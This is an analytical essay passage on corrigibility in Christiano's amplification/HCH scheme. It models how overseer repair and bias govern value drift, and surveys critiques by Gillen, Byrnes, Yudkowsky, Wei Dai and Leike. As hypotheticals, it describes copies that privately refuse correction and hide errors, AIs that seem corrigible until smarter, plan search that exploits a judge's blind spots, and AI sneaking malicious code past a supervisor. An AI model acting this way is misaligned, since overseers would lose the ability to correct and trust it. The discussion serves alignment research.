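A step can be a handover, a day of work or a round of training. Overseers repair a share 1 − *a* of the deviation at each step. If they notice 20% of it and repair half of what they notice, they remove 10%, so *a* = 0.9. If they notice none of it, or don't want to repair it, *a* = 1. Bias is a push in the same direction at every step, such as a language model's tendency towards its own defaults. Noise consists of unrelated mistakes that push in random directions.

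With noise of typical size 0.1 and no bias, the spread of the deviation settles at 0.1/√(1 − *a*²) if *a* is below 1. If *a* = 1, the spread grows with the square root of the number of steps. With a bias of 0.02, the average deviation settles at 0.02/(1 − *a*) if *a* is below 1, or grows by 0.02 at every step if *a* = 1.

| | *a* = 0.9 | *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread caused by noise of 0.1 | Settles at 0.23 | 1.0 after 100 steps and still growing |
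| Average caused by a bias of 0.02 | Settles at 0.2 | 2.0 after 100 steps and still growing |

The premise that the first copy is nearly corrigible sets the starting deviation, which must be below 1. Repair multiplies the deviation by *a* at each step, and *a* depends on both the wish for repair and the ability to notice faults. With *a* = 0.9, the deviation falls by nine tenths after 22 steps, so the exact starting point hardly matters, as Christiano claims. If the deviation exceeds 1, the overseer stops cooperating and *a* jumps to 1 or higher, so the deviation no longer shrinks. The premise that repair outpaces new error means that the average and spread of the deviation both settle well below 1.

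On these figures, it isn't enough for *a* to be slightly below 1. If *a* = 0.99, the overseers repair themselves, but a bias of 0.02 would still push the average past 1 after about 70 steps and eventually toward 2.0. Critics therefore only have to show that the basin's pull is weak compared with the bias, not that there is no basin.

In terms of *a*, Gillen's argument is that the value is well below 1 for faults that show up in tests and equal to 1 for the rest. Byrnes's argument is that values can drift in many directions, each with its own *a*, and that nobody has shown that *a* is below 1 for all of them.

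The number of steps matters as much as *a*. Without any repair, nine handovers in cousin_it's ten-level tree would produce an average drift of only 0.18, with a spread of 0.3. A shallow tree of fresh copies may therefore not need to correct itself much. The basin matters more in a long series of training rounds, or when copies keep their memories.

Nobody has measured *a* for a simulated overseer. The nearest evidence comes from Menon and colleagues' stock-trading agents. Two of them took over a drifted record and generally made the drift worse, as if *a* were above 1, but nobody had trained them to look for inherited faults. Max Harms, who proposes training an AI with corrigibility as its only goal, told Wilbin in an interview that essentially nobody had followed up his proposal with empirical work, such as training runs or benchmarks.

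### Why one bad stage can spoil the rest

The argument that amplification is safe is inductive, like a mathematical proof that shows a statement holds for 1 and that if it holds for any number, it holds for the next. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* quotes a short version of the plan, which is to start with weak agents that aren't doing any dangerous optimization, combine them in a way that adds ability but no dangerous optimization, and repeat.

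The group that trains a new model has to want to find the model's faults, be able to judge its reasoning, and still turn to Hugh when in doubt. The new model then helps oversee its own successor, so each stage has to pass these three traits on to the next.

Closeness to Hugh's values is hard to pass on intact, for the same reason that a purpose gets distorted over a hundred layers of delegation. Christiano hopes that corrigibility will last better, because a model that has become slightly less corrigible will try to correct the change. He can then treat corrigibility as something a model either has or lacks, and worry about definite failures instead of many small errors. As the group becomes more capable, its values may shift, but it will try to manage the shift unless the shift is large enough to destroy its corrigibility.

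The risk of outright failure still accumulates over rounds. If each round has a 98% chance of preserving corrigibility, 20 rounds in a row succeed only 67% of the time. Nothing in the argument suggests that later rounds would restore corrigibility after a failure. Christiano grants that learned corrigibility can break down on unusual inputs and can't protect itself against this. He relies on other methods to prevent it, mainly adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it on them.

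Success in early rounds is also limited evidence about later ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of Christiano's approach, fears that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less able than people, then behave in extreme ways when it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the principle of corrigibility. Christiano replies that the AI wouldn't treat corrigibility as a principle to reconsider, because corrigibility would be part of how it reasons. That might be true of a model that learned to reason under supervision, but it is harder to believe about an emulation, since people do reconsider their principles, including their duty to obey.

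### Which drift is tolerable

According to the FAQ, wrong details are tolerable. Suppose H′ gives privacy 5% less weight than Hugh does. It will misjudge a few close calls about transit plans, but if it still reports its reasons and asks Hugh about difficult cases, he can find the error and correct it. Even a large change may be tolerable if it is visible. A copy that has drifted a long way is still doing its job if it says, "I seem to care about privacy much less than I used to."

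A much smaller change is intolerable if it removes the wish to be corrected. A copy could agree with Hugh about every transit plan but privately decide not to let him change its mind about one of them. This does no harm at first, but the copy's errors on that subject can no longer be corrected, and it has a reason to hide them. An overseer that wants correction but can no longer recognise its faults is nearly as bad, although it won't resist when someone else points them out.

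Small errors are also more dangerous in a judge than in an assistant. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 is harmful but looks excellent to a judge who undervalues privacy. An AI that submitted a random plan would exploit the error 0.1% of the time. An AI that drew up 10,000 plans and submitted the one the judge would like best would almost certainly generate at least one such plan and would tend to choose it. The FAQ's tolerance for wrong details is therefore more convincing for assistants than for overseers of an AI that searches for plans they will approve. An overseer could reduce the danger by refusing to approve unusual plans until Hugh has looked at them.

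### When the reviewers have drifted too

Reviewers who have drifted in the same direction as the work they review see only the difference between the work's deviation and their own. In the model, suppose reviewers repair 10% of the deviation they can see and the bias is 0.02 per step.

| Share of the deviation that reviewers have too | *a* | Where the average settles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.2 |
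| 50% | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| All of it | 1 | Nowhere; 2.0 after 100 steps |

Reviewers who have all drifted in exactly the same way may still be willing to accept Hugh's correction, but he has no reason to correct them if every report he receives is reassuring.

Hugh, or a fresh copy of him, can lower *a* by judging some of the cases from the original material before reading anyone's opinion of it. As with fresh training examples, this helps only with cases he can judge alone.

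### Whether the original is the right place to return to

In the model, a deviation of zero means perfect agreement with Hugh. Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, points out that an overseer may be wrong about his own values. The overseer may give too much weight to an ideology of his time, avoid arguments against his moral beliefs, or prefer advisers who agree with him. He and a corrigible AI then form a single system with distorted values, which the AI's deference to him does not correct. A tree of copies that corrected its drift would therefore still return to Hugh's mistakes.

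Wei Dai concludes that corrigibility is safe only if there is also a broad basin of attraction around the overseer's *true* values, so that someone who starts with distorted values ends up with the right ones. He notes that this assumes people can be wrong about their values. But if such a basin exists, it would also help an AI trying to learn human values directly, and corrigibility would lose much of its advantage over that approach.

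One commenter guessed that the basin is very thin in some directions and very thick in others. Sufficiently careful people might correct mistakes in their thinking faster than they make new ones, because it is harder to be wrong about general principles of good reasoning than about particular values. Wei Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough. He generously estimated that three people were working full time on how to improve philosophical reasoning and people's preferences about their own future values in relation to AI risk.

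Another commenter defended corrigibility by arguing that wrong values are a catastrophe only if they become permanent, and that a corrigible AI leaves people free to change their minds. Wei Dai replied that people who don't want to hear objections could make their errors permanent even if nothing in the AI's goals did so. An AI that had learned their values might even be safer in this respect, because others could examine what it had learned and notice the problem. For a tree of copies, this is a reason to ask Hugh how he decides when to change his mind, as well as what he thinks now.

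### HCH without the drift

Wei Dai also questions whether HCH would be a good target even if every copy stayed identical to the original. In a 2023 discussion of OpenAI's alignment plans, he asked for positive arguments that it would be, given how unreliable human reasoning is. He wrote that almost everyone is overconfident about morality and many other topics that matter for AI alignment, and that even most professional decision theorists seem to him to favour the wrong theory of rational choice. He invited others to imagine how a future historian would explain why HCH was a good target even though human reasoning was very unreliable.

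Having more time than any person and being able to check its work would help the tree avoid careless mistakes. But if most trained specialists still get a question wrong after years of thought, a billion copies of one person may settle on the same wrong answer with more confidence. Low drift would then be evidence that the tree is stable, but not that its answers are good.

By then Christiano had come to think it unlikely that amplification, or the related method of having AIs debate each other, would scale up indefinitely without major conceptual progress, which he was working on. He still expected methods that split tasks into parts to be useful for systems somewhat more capable than people. He also distinguished the case for his own scheme from the case for that of Jan Leike, who then led alignment at OpenAI. He said Leike's approach depends on whether a team of weaker agents can defend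 itself against a stronger one, rather than on HCH being good.

According to Leike, a motivated human supervisor with an AI helper must be able to catch malicious code that a similarly smart AI tries to slip past her. This requires much less than enlightened judgment. She can be wrong about ethics and decision theory and still recognise sabotage when her helper points it out, but she has to want to find it. If designers replaced her with a simulated human, most drift in its opinions would do little harm to this defence. The defence would fail, however, if the simulation stopped caring whether the code was safe, no matter how good its helper was.
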